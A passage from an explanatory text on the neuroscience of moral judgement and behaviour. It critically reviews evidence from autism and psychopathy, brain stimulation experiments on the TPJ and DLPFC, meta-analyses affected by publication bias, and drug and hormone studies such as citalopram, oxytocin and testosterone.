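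In 1996, Blair found that autistic children distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Blair and colleagues add that autistic children usually recognise facial expressions as well as other children of the same mental age. Autistic children have more trouble with rules that depend on what someone else might think. In one story, a stranger hears a baby crying in a park and checks inside its nappy in case it is hurt. Most people see at once that the baby's carer would be alarmed. Autistic people are less likely to find the behaviour inappropriate, probably because they don't imagine what the carer would suspect.

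Mentalising also matters in judging accidents, such as the case of the woman who poisons her friend with a powder she believes is sugar. Joseph Moran, Liane Young and colleagues found in 2011 that autistic adults gave her innocent belief less weight and judged such accidents more harshly than non-autistic adults did. The autistic adults could pass simple tests of understanding false beliefs, so they seemed to have this ability but use it less in their moral judgements. If anything, their harsher judgements suggest concern for the victim's suffering rather than callousness.

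Young and colleagues reported in 2012 that psychopathic prisoners showed the opposite tendency, judging accidental harms more leniently than other prisoners did. Psychopaths may find it easy to excuse the woman with the powder because her friend's death arouses little feeling that would lead them to blame her.

### Is this a double dissociation?

| Ability | Psychopathy | Autism |
|---|---|---|
| Working out what others think | Mostly normal | Often impaired |
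| Concern for people who suffer | Reduced | Mostly normal |
| Telling moral rules from conventions | Disputed | Normal |
| Judging accidental harm | More lenient than usual | Harsher than usual |

The first two rows have the form of a double dissociation, but the last two do not. If Aharoni and colleagues are right, both groups can tell moral rules from conventions. Their judgements of accidents differ from those of controls in opposite directions on a single scale, the same weaker pattern as in the comparison of vmPFC and hippocampal patients.

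The best evidence for the first two rows comes from a 2010 experiment in which Alice Jones, Francesca Happé and colleagues gave the same tests to 96 boys aged 9 to 16. Some had psychopathic tendencies, some were autistic, some had behaviour problems without psychopathic tendencies, and the rest had none of these. Compared with the boys with no problems, those with psychopathic tendencies reported less fear and less concern for victims of aggression, but did not differ significantly in their ability to take another person's perspective. The autistic boys had trouble with this, but they cared about victims as much as the boys with no problems did. Since the boys with other behaviour problems showed neither impairment, bad behaviour alone doesn't explain the lack of concern.

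This is reasonably good evidence that concern for others and mentalising are separable components, but the groups were small enough to hide modest impairments in the abilities that looked normal, and the boys described their own feelings, which a manipulative boy could misreport in either direction. Both conditions also develop over many years, unlike a stroke in an adult, so we can't assume that the rest of the mind developed as it otherwise would have. An autistic child may learn by explicit reasoning what other children pick up by intuition, and a callous child may become good at reading people because it helps him get what he wants. The test scores therefore show that a person can have one ability without the other, but not that the two develop independently.

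## Brain stimulation experiments

Brain stimulation gives researchers much more control than studying brain injuries or developmental conditions does. They can alter activity in part of a healthy adult's brain for a few minutes and see whether the person judges or behaves differently.

### Four ways to alter brain activity

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head produces brief magnetic pulses, which create electric currents in the cortex underneath and make neurons fire. A few pulses can interrupt what an area is doing at that moment, while a long series can change how readily its neurons fire for a while afterwards. According to Camara, Sergiou and colleagues in *On the possibility to modulate psychopathic traits via non-invasive brain stimulation*, 5 to 20 pulses a second usually make an area more excitable, and fewer than 5 a second usually make it less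 excitable.

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak, steady current, usually of 1 or 2 milliamps, between electrodes on the scalp for 5 to 20 minutes. *tDCS effect on prosocial behavior* (Yuan, Tolomeo and colleagues, 2022) explains that the current changes how likely neurons are to fire but does not make them fire by itself. Neurons under the positive electrode (the anode) usually become more excitable, and those under the negative electrode (the cathode) less so.

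Transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) uses a current that reverses direction many times a second. Groups of neurons tend to fire in rhythms, and researchers aim to synchronise those rhythms with the current. Applying the same rhythm to two brain areas at once may synchronise their activity with each other.

These methods mainly reach the surface of the brain, while the vmPFC lies deeper. Temporal interference stimulation is designed to reach deeper areas using two currents that alternate too fast to affect neurons. Where they cross, they produce a combined current whose strength rises and falls more slowly. For example, currents of 2,000 and 2,010 cycles a second produce a combined current whose strength rises and falls ten times a second. Researchers place the electrodes so that the currents cross in the target area.

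The labels "excitatory" and "inhibitory" are not fully reliable. Researchers established excitatory and inhibitory effects mainly in the areas that control movement. A magnetic pulse there can make a muscle twitch, and the size of the twitch shows how excitable the area is. Stimulating the areas involved in moral behaviour produces no such signal. Camara and colleagues found that one supposedly inhibitory method, continuous bursts of magnetic pulses, often seemed to increase generosity and sympathy, though they had expected a decrease.

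### Why a sham control helps

Sham stimulation is a fake version of the treatment. With direct current, researchers usually switch the current off after a few seconds, so participants feel the same tingling at the start. With magnetic pulses, they may use a fake coil or stimulate a different area. They randomly assign people to real or sham stimulation, or give both to the same people in a random order.

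Stimulation experiments with random assignment avoid several problems that weaken the evidence from lesions. Reckless people are no more likely than others to be in the stimulated group, the results include participants whose behaviour did not change, and the brain has only minutes to compensate. If the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the stimulation is the likely cause of any difference in their average behaviour.

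A change in moral behaviour after brain stimulation doesn't show that the targeted area was responsible. Currents spread, and altering one area can affect others connected to it. Participants may also notice whether they are getting real or sham stimulation, especially if the real stimulation is more uncomfortable. In the experiments Camara and colleagues reviewed, researchers often didn't clearly describe how they kept participants from knowing, or check whether this had worked.

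### Disrupting the TPJ

If the TPJ supports mentalising, disrupting it should make people give less weight to what an agent believed or intended. Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) tested this with magnetic pulses in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial stimulation*. In one experiment, eight people received 25 minutes of stimulation before reading stories about harmful acts. In another, 12 people received a half-second burst while making each judgement. Participants in both experiments rated the acts from 1 (absolutely forbidden) to 7 (absolutely permissible).

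In both experiments, participants relied less on the agent's beliefs after stimulation of the right TPJ than of a control area. The effect was clearest for attempted harms, such as the failed poisoning, which participants judged more permissible. Young told Live Science, in *Morality Altered by Brain Stimulation*, that participants also judged accidents more harshly. Both changes are consistent with a shift in weight from beliefs to outcomes.

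The effect was modest. Rebecca Saxe, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the stimulation biases moral judgements but does not completely reverse them. The experiments involved only 20 people, and later results differ on which judgements change. *Cathodal Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on the Right Temporo-Parietal Junction* (Leloup, Dongo Miletich and colleagues, 2016) reports that stimulating this area sometimes mainly affects judgements of attempted harms and sometimes mainly those of accidental ones.

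The agent's beliefs matter less in sacrificial dilemmas such as the trolley case, where everyone knows what will happen. In *tDCS Over DLPFC Leads to Less Utilitarian Response in Moral-Personal Judgment*, direct current over the TPJ on both sides did not change people's answers to any kind of dilemma, as we should expect if the TPJ contributes mentalising rather than moral judgement in general. However, *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a review, describes an experiment in which three quick magnetic pulses to the right TPJ reduced utilitarian responses to dilemmas about indirect harm. The direct-current experiment excited the TPJ on one side while inhibiting it on the other, so two effects might have cancelled out.

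These results support the idea that mentalising is a component that researchers can weaken without stopping people from making moral judgements. The vmPFC is involved as well as the TPJ, since patients with vmPFC damage also excuse attempted harms.

### The DLPFC and unfair offers

Young's experiments measured judgement. The best-known experiments on the right DLPFC measured what people did with real money.

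*Diminishing Reciprocal Fairness by Disrupting the Right Prefrontal Cortex* (Knoch, 2006) tested 52 adults in the ultimatum game, 36 of whom received slow magnetic pulses to the left or right side of the brain (Science News, *Right brain area linked to fairness*). According to Scientific American, players accepted the most unfair offer, four out of 20 units of money, 44.7% of the time after right-side stimulation, 14.7% after left-side stimulation and 9.3% in the control group. About 37% of the right-side group (roughly seven people) accepted every unfair offer, and nobody in the other groups did.

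The players with a disrupted right DLPFC still judged the offers very unfair. Their behaviour changed while their judgement stayed much the same, as in the accountant EVR, but here the experimenters caused the change. Knoch's team concluded that the area helps people act on their sense of fairness by resisting the temptation of money.

It is less clear whether the players became less moral. Rejecting an unfair offer punishes greed at a personal cost, but it also leaves both players with nothing. Someone who accepts four units may be more selfish, more patient or less angry.

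### Norm compliance

Christian Ruff, Giuseppe Ugazio and Ernst Fehr studied a different kind of fairness in 2013. One player received money and decided how much to give to another, who could punish a stingy offer in some rounds but not in others. The researchers applied direct current over the right lateral prefrontal cortex, an area that includes much of the DLPFC.

Excitatory stimulation made people give more when they faced punishment but less when they did not. Inhibitory stimulation had the opposite effects. Neither type changed what people thought was fair or how much punishment they expected.

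These results suggest that the area helps people adjust their behaviour to the consequences, rather than simply making them more or less moral. A person who gives generously only when somebody might punish them is obeying a norm, but not out of concern for the other player. Anyone hoping to use stimulation to improve people would therefore have to choose which kind of behaviour to improve at the expense of the other.

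### Honesty in a die-rolling game

In *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation* (Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues, 2017), 145 people rolled a die and reported the results. Each roll had a 50% chance of winning 9 Swiss francs, and participants could lie about the outcome. The researchers could not tell which individuals lied, but they could estimate how much a group lied.

Chicago Booth Review's *Can Brain Stimulation Make Someone More Honest?* (2017) reports that the sham group claimed to have won on 68% of rolls, compared with 58% for people who received excitatory direct current over the right DLPFC. Honest reporting would give a rate of about 50%, so the sham group made about 18 false claims in every 100 rolls. About 50 of those rolls were losing ones, so people lied on roughly 36% (18 ÷ 50) of the occasions when lying would pay. The same calculation gives 16% for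 the stimulated group. The researchers estimated 37% for the sham group and 15% for the stimulated group.

In a follow-up experiment with 156 people, the stimulation reduced cheating only when participants kept the money themselves. When the money went to another person, they cheated as much as the control group. The stimulation therefore seems to have changed how people resolved a conflict between honesty and their own gain, rather than giving them a general respect for the truth.

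In PsyPost's *Non-invasive brain stimulation can increase honest behavior*, Alain Cohn, one of the researchers, warned that the stimulation affected only people who felt a moral conflict, so it may not work on habitual cheats. If he is right, the stimulation strengthens an existing moral motive but cannot create one.

The experiments on the right DLPFC all made people choose between a norm and money. *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* points out that this leaves open whether the area also matters for moral choices without financial consequences.

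### Synchronising two areas to increase altruism

Some theorists think moral conduct depends on how brain areas work together, which stimulating one area cannot test directly. Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, tried to alter the connection between two areas. They had previously found that people whose fast (gamma) rhythms were more closely synchronised between frontal and parietal areas were more altruistic when they had less money than the other person.

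In the new experiment, 44 students chose between two ways of dividing money with another participant. Both options gave the student less than the other person in some trials, and more in others. The researchers applied alternating currents in step over the frontal and parietal sites. They used a gamma rhythm of 72 cycles a second in some blocks, a slower rhythm of 12 in others, and sham stimulation in the rest. The slower rhythm is a useful control because it sends current through the same areas.

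| Stimulation | Altruistic choices | When the student had less money than the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma rhythm | 16% | 12% |
| Slower rhythm | 14% | 10% |
| Sham | 15% | 10% |

Each student made about 104 usable choices under each kind of stimulation, so the gamma rhythm led to only one or two extra altruistic choices per person. Hu and colleagues still write that altruism can be "substantially enhanced" this way.

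The statistical evidence is also borderline. The p-values for the main comparisons were 0.032 against the slower rhythm and 0.028 against sham, but these came from one-tailed tests, which look only for an increase in altruism. Hu and colleagues had predicted an increase, which is the usual justification for a one-tailed test. A two-tailed test, which also looks for a decrease, would roughly double the p-values to about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence intervals for both comparisons include zero.

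Two-tailed tests did show an effect when the student had less money than the other person, but the difference between the two situations was not significant, so the data do not show that the stimulation works in only one of them.

The gamma rhythm might also just make people choose more carelessly. When people pick the altruistic option only 15% of the time, random mistakes will make them look kinder. The researchers tested this by comparing models of the choices. In the best model, the rhythm did not change how consistently people chose, but it raised the average weight they gave to the other person's money from 0.13 to 0.15. This makes carelessness a less likely explanation, although the weights are estimated from the same choices and so are not independent evidence.

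The researchers did not record brain activity during the stimulation, so they could not confirm that it synchronised the two areas. They also did not test out-of-step stimulation, because their simulations suggested that its currents might overlap between the sites. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that stimulating both areas with a fast rhythm increases altruism slightly, but not that synchronisation is the reason.

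### Stimulating the vmPFC to widen a moral gap

People often judge others by standards they don't meet themselves. Valley Liu, Xiaochu Zhang and colleagues investigated this in another 2026 paper, which Dolan (2026) describes in *The neuroscience of hypocrisy points to a communication breakdown in the brain*. In a card game, 58 participants could earn more by lying to another player. They then watched somebody else play and rated how moral that person's choices were. Profit strongly influenced the participants' own choices, but their ratings depended on whether the other person was honest.

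In participants whose behaviour was more consistent with their ratings, the vmPFC showed similar patterns of activity in both tasks. In less consistent participants, the patterns differed, and the vmPFC was less strongly connected to areas that process rewards and moral rules while they made their own choices.

To test whether the vmPFC helps cause this consistency, the researchers gave 52 new participants either temporal interference stimulation aimed at the vmPFC or a sham version. Those who received real stimulation showed a wider gap between their own behaviour and their judgements of others.

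Dolan's claim that this proves the vmPFC directly controls moral consistency is too strong. Each group had only about 26 people. A sham comparison can show that stimulation had an effect, but researchers would also have to aim the same currents elsewhere to show that the vmPFC was responsible. A wider gap between how people behave and how they judge others could also come from lying more, from judging others more harshly, or from both. Even so, the result fits the evidence from patients with vmPFC damage, who can often say what is right but have trouble acting on it.

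### How publication bias exaggerates small effects

Most of these experiments had few participants, so a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, should give a more reliable estimate. Yuan and colleagues combined 29 papers on direct current stimulation and prosocial behaviour, which they defined broadly to include empathy and mentalising. Excitatory stimulation increased prosocial behaviour by 0.27 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people vary). If behaviour follows a bell curve, the average stimulated person would then be more prosocial than about 61% of the sham group, compared with 50% if the stimulation had no effect.

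Inhibitory stimulation reduced prosocial behaviour by 0.19. Yuan and colleagues describe this effect as significant, but its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold.

Small experiments often miss small effects. If the true effect is 0.27 and a researcher tests 25 people with real stimulation and 25 with sham, the chance of a significant result is only about 15%. The difference would have to be at least 0.57 to be significant, so every significant result would be more than twice the true effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the researcher would need about 215 people in each group. Experiments that test the same people under both conditions can usually manage with fewer.

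If journals mostly publish significant results, the average published effect will be too high, and combining the papers will not fix it. Yuan and colleagues looked for this publication bias and found little sign of it, but the usual tests can miss it when effects vary as much as they do in this field.

A more recent meta-analysis reached a very different conclusion about the right DLPFC. *Is the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex causally implicated in prosocial behaviour?* combined 81 results from 33 papers in which people played social games for money. Before correction for publication bias, excitatory stimulation reduced selfishness and inhibitory stimulation increased it, as expected. But the evidence of publication bias was strong, and after the researchers corrected for it, the data were about four times as likely if stimulation had no effect as if it had some effect. Someone who had considered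 the two equally likely should now put the chance of no effect at about 80%.

Four to one is not overwhelming, and the correction depends on assumptions about which results researchers fail to publish. The analysis estimates an average, so it doesn't show that every individual finding is false. But it weakens the case for a causal role of the right DLPFC in unselfish behaviour, which rests largely on experiments such as those by Knoch, Ruff and Maréchal.

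*Causal role of right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex for norm-guided social decision making* (Christian and Soutschek, 2022) had already found no significant overall effect of magnetic stimulation of this area. It did find an effect when people had to weigh their own interests against another player's intentions and expectations of fairness, as in Knoch's experiment, but no evidence of an effect on simple giving. The later analysis casts doubt on the effect in games like Knoch's, because its corrected estimate for them was also close to zero.

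### Is the evidence better for the TPJ?

The evidence for the TPJ seems stronger. *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior* (Soutschek and Mattes, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 160 results from 94 papers with 4,073 participants. The table shows the average effect on several kinds of social behaviour and the range in which each average probably lies.

| Behaviour | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
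|---|---|---|
| Sharing at a personal cost | 0.44 | 0.29 to 0.60 |
| Moral judgement | 0.35 | 0.14 to 0.57 |
| Responding to unfairness | 0.34 | 0.09 to 0.58 |
| Deceiving or detecting deception | 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.79 |
| Empathy | 0.17 | −0.09 to 0.44 |

Soutschek and Mattes conclude that the TPJ affects moral judgement and fairness, but they found no significant effect on deception. The average effects on deception and moral judgement are almost identical, but the estimate for deception comes from only five papers and is too imprecise to rule out zero. The results therefore do not show that the TPJ matters for moral judgement but not for lying.

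The figure for empathy is about half as large as the figures for moral judgement and fairness. This fits the theory that mentalising and sharing another person's feelings are separate components, but the evidence comes from only nine papers, and its interval overlaps with the others.

The researchers found signs of publication bias in experiments on distinguishing one's own perspective from another person's, which include those on mentalising, but not in experiments on moral judgement and fairness. As with Yuan's analysis, the absence of such signs is reassuring but not conclusive. Magnetic stimulation had larger effects than electrical stimulation, perhaps because it is more precise. For behaviour guided by norms, the effect sizes were 0.53 for magnetic and 0.31 for electrical stimulation.

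Reviewers also seem to have interpreted at least some of the same results in opposite ways. Soutschek and Mattes write that strengthening the TPJ makes people more willing to share and that disrupting it makes them less willing. But Camara and colleagues list two experiments in which inhibitory stimulation of the right TPJ made people more generous. Both are also in Soutschek and Mattes's analysis, and Soutschek led one of them.

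### Contradictory results on lying

There is only poor evidence that stimulation affects lying in situations other than the one in Maréchal's experiment. According to *Both High Cognitive Load and Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, the few experiments that applied direct current to the prefrontal cortex while people lied had contradictory results and negligible effects.

One positive result shows how fragile such findings can be. In *Stimulating the Right Temporoparietal Junction with tDCS Decreases Deception in Moral Hypocrisy*, about 30 people received each kind of stimulation. In one condition, 74% of people who received excitatory direct current over the right TPJ deceived others, compared with 94% of the sham group, a difference of about six people. In the other condition, the figures were 77% and 94%, and the difference was not significant. The title describes a decrease in deception,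 but the rate under excitatory stimulation was almost the same in both conditions. The experiment also found no significant effect of stimulation on how often people deceived.

When researchers measure several outcomes in several conditions, some differences are likely to be statistically significant by chance. Maréchal's larger experiment is better evidence, but someone needs to repeat it with many more people.

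### Could stimulation treat psychopathy?

Camara and colleagues asked whether stimulation could increase the empathy, guilt and concern for others that people with psychopathy lack. They combined 122 results from 64 experiments. The average effect was 0.54 for excitatory magnetic stimulation and 0.56 for excitatory direct current. Without one unusual experiment, these averages fell to 0.39 and 0.33.

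The effects behind these averages also vary widely between experiments. For excitatory direct current, the researchers estimated that the true effect in a similar future experiment would probably lie between −1.38 and 2.04. If the true effects follow a bell curve of that width, about 35% of such experiments would have an effect in the wrong direction, which might mean that people become less caring.

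More than 90% of the experiments involved healthy adults. The only one that tested people with psychopathy found no effect. A single result can't rule out that stimulation could work in this group, but it is consistent with Cohn's suggestion that stimulation helps only people who already feel a conflict.

### How large and how lasting the changes are

The published average effects are mostly between about 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, and publication bias has probably inflated at least some of them. Even in the more dramatic findings, stimulation changed how often people did something. They lied less often for money or accepted more unfair offers, but they could still tell right from wrong.

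The changes are probably also brief. Yuan and colleagues report that about ten minutes of direct current can affect the brain for over an hour afterwards. Most experiments consist of a single session and measure behaviour during the stimulation or soon after it, so they cannot show whether any effect lasts longer.

Repeating the treatment might make the changes last, as it seems to do for some psychiatric symptoms, but there is little evidence on moral behaviour. In Camara's analysis, excitatory direct current had an average effect of 0.43 in experiments with one session and a non-significant 0.16 in those with several. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this does not show that repetition makes stimulation less effective. A few small trials are more encouraging. In one, autistic adults reported better social relationships after ten sessions of magnetic stimulation over the medial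 prefrontal cortex.

Stimulation can probably nudge particular judgements and choices for a short time, but researchers have not yet shown that it can change a lasting moral disposition. None of the experiments described here followed people for months to see whether they had become more honest or generous in daily life.

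## Drugs and hormones

Drugs and hormones alter chemical signalling between neurons, usually in many brain areas at once. To test their effects, researchers randomly assign volunteers to take either the drug or a placebo, a lookalike with no active ingredient, which serves the same purpose as sham stimulation. In a double-blind experiment, neither the volunteers nor the staff who deal with them know who took which. A difference between the groups does not show which mental process the drug changed.

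### Serotonin and harm

Serotonin is a neurotransmitter, a chemical that neurons release to signal to other neurons. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* reports that rats with very little serotonin became insensitive to punishment. People usually hesitate when they expect something unpleasant, but they stop hesitating when researchers modestly lower their serotonin. If serotonin also affects how people respond to the thought of hurting someone else, raising it should make them more reluctant to do harm.

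In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Molly Crockett and three colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that stops neurons from reabsorbing serotonin and so prolongs its effects. They compared it with a placebo and with atomoxetine, which acts similarly on another neurotransmitter, noradrenaline. Citalopram made people less likely to approve of killing one person directly to save several, as in the footbridge case, and less likely to reject unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Both effects were stronger in people with high empathy.

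Crockett's team explained both results by harm aversion, since a player who rejects an offer also takes money away from the other player. *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions* reports that people with lowered serotonin rejected more offers, which supports this explanation. But accepting an unfair offer also earns the player money, which is how Knoch's team explained the effect of magnetic stimulation in the same game. The ultimatum game alone therefore cannot show whether a player who accepts more unfair offers has become kinder or greedier.

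The 2015 experiment by Crockett and colleagues avoids this problem because participants had to give up money to spare somebody pain. In one part, 89 people took 30 mg of citalopram or a placebo, waited three hours for the drug to reach its peak, and then did the task that trades money against electric shocks. The table shows the average amount of money they needed to accept one extra shock.

| Who would receive the shock | Placebo | Citalopram | Increase |
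|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 35p | 60p | 71% |
| A stranger | 44p | 73p | 66% |

The average participant on placebo would accept £5 to give a stranger ten extra shocks, while the average participant on citalopram would refuse. Both would accept £8. The drug therefore raised the price at which people would hurt a stranger, but did not make them refuse altogether.

Citalopram increased how much money people would give up to prevent pain, by about as much for their own pain as for a stranger's. In frontotemporal dementia, harm aversion was instead lower for both, by a similar amount. In both cases, moral behaviour seems to have changed because of a change in a more general process, how heavily people weigh bad outcomes against money.

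Another 86 people took a placebo or 150 mg of levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine, a neurotransmitter involved in reward and movement. Levodopa did not significantly change how averse people were to harming themselves or the stranger. But people on placebo cared more about the stranger's pain than their own, and those on levodopa did not. Over the whole experiment, the levodopa group chose about ten more shocks for the stranger than the placebo group did.

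The data only partly support Crockett and colleagues' description of the effects of citalopram and levodopa as dissociable. The drugs differed in their effect on harm aversion (p = 0.023), but did not differ significantly in their effect on the extra care for strangers (p = 0.152). These results therefore don't establish that levodopa reduces this extra care while citalopram leaves it unchanged.

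The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Participants could not tell whether they had taken a drug. They had to press a key to cause more harm in half of the trials and to prevent it in the other half, so a drug that only slowed their key presses would not have reduced harm in both. The effects were larger in lighter people, who received more of the drug for their weight, though body weight may also be related to a person's normal brain chemistry.

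The participants were healthy and took a single dose. Patients usually take citalopram for months, and Crockett and colleagues warn that it probably affects them differently.

### Does oxytocin increase trust?

Oxytocin is a hormone that helps control childbirth and breastfeeding and also acts in the brain. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that a nasal spray of oxytocin made people more trusting. They used the trust game, in which the experimenter triples whatever an investor sends to a stranger. The 29 investors who took oxytocin sent 17% more than the 29 who took a placebo.

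The evidence that oxytocin makes people invest more money with strangers was weaker than its reputation suggests. The p-value was 0.029 on a one-tailed test and would have been about 0.06 on a two-tailed test. Oxytocin also had no effect on how much the strangers returned. Returning money to someone who trusted you is a clearer case of moral behaviour than investing it, because investing is partly a bet on the other person's honesty.

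By December 2013, the paper had 1,673 citations, but McCullough (2013), in *The Trouble with Oxytocin, Part I*, found only five later experiments that had tested oxytocin in the trust game. Two years later, he and two colleagues published a critical review. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide*, they counted six failures to replicate the result and concluded that there was no robust evidence that oxytocin causes trust.

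Using a different test of trust, researchers in Belgium had reported that people on oxytocin were less careful about sealing an envelope that contained private information about them. The effect was one of the largest found for oxytocin on behaviour. The same laboratory tried twice to repeat the result and failed both times (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015, *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*). The group later wrote that journals had repeatedly rejected its null results, an example of publication bias.

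Fehr then joined a team that set out to settle the question. *What makes us trust another person*, by Declerck, Boone and colleagues, describes the team's experiment with 677 men. They published their predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data. Participants in the 2005 experiment had met briefly before playing, but later researchers had left out this step, so the team tested men both with and without it. Oxytocin had no effect among men who had met. Among those who had not, it seemed to make generally distrustful men more trusting. The team noticed this only when exploring the data afterwards, so the finding needed a separate test.

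In 2026, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues recruited 359 men who had scored low on a trust questionnaire and had them play an investment game anonymously (*Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*). According to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, men on oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money than men on placebo. Each investor had 12 euros and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 (AlphaGalileo, *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, 2026). If the placebo group sent 6 euros on average, a 15% increase would be 90 cents, the same as if between a fifth and a quarter of the men had each sent 4 euros more.

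The researchers also pooled their data with those of a comparable earlier experiment and found an increase of almost 17% among 578 men. This figure is less reliable than the 15%, because the hypothesis seems to have come from the earlier data. The effect in those data works out at roughly 20%, and effects that researchers notice because they look large tend to shrink when retested.

Kroll, Schruers and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Absence of a meaningful effect of intranasal oxytocin on trusting behavior*. They tested 211 people and found no effect. To find out whether they had missed one, they used an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a limit set in advance. The test was inconclusive on their own data, but when they added 321 of Declerck's participants, the effect fell within the range they considered too small for most laboratories to study.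 They also found no sign that oxytocin worked better in people with low trust.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of oxytocin on money entrusted |
|---|---|---|
| Kosfeld and colleagues, 2005 | 58 investors | 17% increase |
| Declerck and colleagues, 2020 | 677 men | None overall; possible increase in distrustful men who had not met the other player |
| Vogt and colleagues, 2026 | 359 distrustful men | About 15% increase |
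| Kroll and colleagues | 211 people | None |

Both later teams could be right, since the men in Vogt's study never met the other player, while Kroll's team was repeating the 2005 experiment and probably included the brief meeting. Vogt's result would then be a new, narrower claim about distrustful men in anonymous games rather than a confirmation of the 2005 finding, and nobody has explained why a brief meeting would cancel the effect. Fehr suggests that oxytocin may strengthen the expectation that others will cooperate, or reduce the fear of being cheated. Either would change a person's predictions about others rather than their concern for them.

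### Oxytocin and harm aversion

Two recent experiments tested whether oxytocin affects people's willingness to hurt others. For *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* (2024), Zheng, Wang and colleagues recruited 180 men and women and analysed the results of 162. Participants took oxytocin, vasopressin (a related hormone that some researchers associate with aggression) or a placebo. They then imagined themselves harming someone in cartoon scenes and answered sacrificial dilemmas.

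People on oxytocin reported more guilt and shame about deliberate harm than the placebo group, by about half a standard deviation, but not about accidents. They were also less likely to approve of directly harming one person to save others. The oxytocin and vasopressin groups did not differ significantly on the dilemmas (p = 0.174), although the paper's title suggests a contrast between them. Guilt and approval were measured in separate tasks, so the results do not show that guilt made people less likely to approve of the harm.

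*Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* used real money and shocks with 46 men, each of whom did the task once on oxytocin and once on placebo. The researchers had planned to recruit 60. Oxytocin restored the extra concern for another person's pain that disappears when people are trying to avoid losing money. It also made the men more likely to describe the task as harming others.

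Yet the men also chose the more painful option more often on oxytocin. In a hypothetical case, a man on placebo chooses the gentler option 60% of the time for both himself and the stranger. On oxytocin, he chooses it 40% of the time for himself and 50% for the stranger. His extra concern for the stranger rises from zero to 10 percentage points, but the stranger receives more shocks. The average in the experiment includes shocks to the men themselves, so it doesn't show that strangers fared worse. Still, it is hard to describe the result simply as an increase in harm aversion.

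Other effects depend on who takes the hormone. Dolan (2026), in *Oxytocin has opposite effects on men's generosity depending on their childhood experiences*, reports that oxytocin increased donations among people who had faced more adversity as children. Such patterns can arise by chance, so researchers need to retest them on new people, as Vogt's team did.

### Testosterone

Small experiments on testosterone have also had conflicting results. Some researchers found that it made men less generous, and others found that it made women offer more in the ultimatum game. The experiments with significant effects had between 24 and 118 participants.

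Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, gave 1,000 men either 11 mg of testosterone in a nasal gel or a placebo. They tested nine predictions about fairness, trust, generosity, charity, competition and risk, and found no support for any of them. In the dictator game, men on testosterone gave an average of 4 cents less out of $10, and the true difference probably lies between 30 cents less and 22 cents more. This is strong evidence against a sizeable short-term effect in men, but weak evidence about women or about how testosterone affects the developing brain.

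### Drugs that calm and drugs that heighten empathy

In 2013, Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues found that a 40 mg dose of propranolol, which slows the heart and blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline, made people more likely to judge up-close harm unacceptable. If bodily arousal makes people reluctant to push the man off the bridge, the drug should have had the opposite effect. The same year, Adam Perkins and colleagues reported that lorazepam, an anti-anxiety drug, made people more willing to approve up-close harm, and that a higher dose had a larger effect.

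Both drugs have a calming effect, but they pushed people's answers in opposite directions. "Emotion" is therefore too broad to be a single component. Reluctance to harm may depend less on a racing heart than on something like anxiety about what one is about to do, which lorazepam reduces. Lorazepam also causes drowsiness and impairs memory, and these effects could have changed the answers too.

MDMA (ecstasy) makes people feel close to others. In a 2019 experiment by Anthony Gabay and colleagues, 20 men who took 100 mg cooperated more with partners who had proved trustworthy, but not with untrustworthy ones. They could apparently still tell the two apart. In 2017 Thomas Pokorny and colleagues found that psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, increased emotional empathy in 32 people but did not change their answers to moral dilemmas, a single dissociation between sharing someone's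 feelings and judging what to do. Participants can usually tell when they have taken either drug, so their expectations may explain some of the effects.

### Gambling on Parkinson's drugs and judgement in alcohol dependence

Doctors sometimes change behaviour by accident. Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that produce dopamine, and many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate it. Some of them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. In a 2010 study of 3,090 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues found at least one of these problems in 17% of those on an agonist and 7% of the others.

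In 2005 Leann Dodd and colleagues described 11 patients who became compulsive gamblers while taking dopamine agonists. In four of them, the problem took longer to appear than in the others, and it stopped after they came off the drug. As in the case of the teacher with the tumour, this reversal is good evidence of causation. Gambling is not immoral in itself, but it can lead people to deceive their families and spend money that isn't theirs. The drug seems to strengthen the pull of a reward rather than erase the person's knowledge of right and wrong.

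The evidence on alcohol is much weaker. Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues (2012), in *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, gave the Iowa scenarios to 20 men with alcohol dependence, who had been sober for about 12 weeks on average, and 20 healthy men. The patients approved of direct harm that would save others more often than the healthy men did, but the two groups rated everyday wrongs, such as keeping too much change from a shop, similarly.

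Khemiri and colleagues suggest that years of drinking had damaged the patients' vmPFC. But they compared existing groups, and people who feel less distress at harming others may be more likely to become dependent on alcohol. The patients were also more depressed, smoked more and answered every kind of question more slowly. The researchers also did not show that the difference was specific to direct harm, because the test for that was not significant (p = 0.090).

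### Why a chemical is not a component

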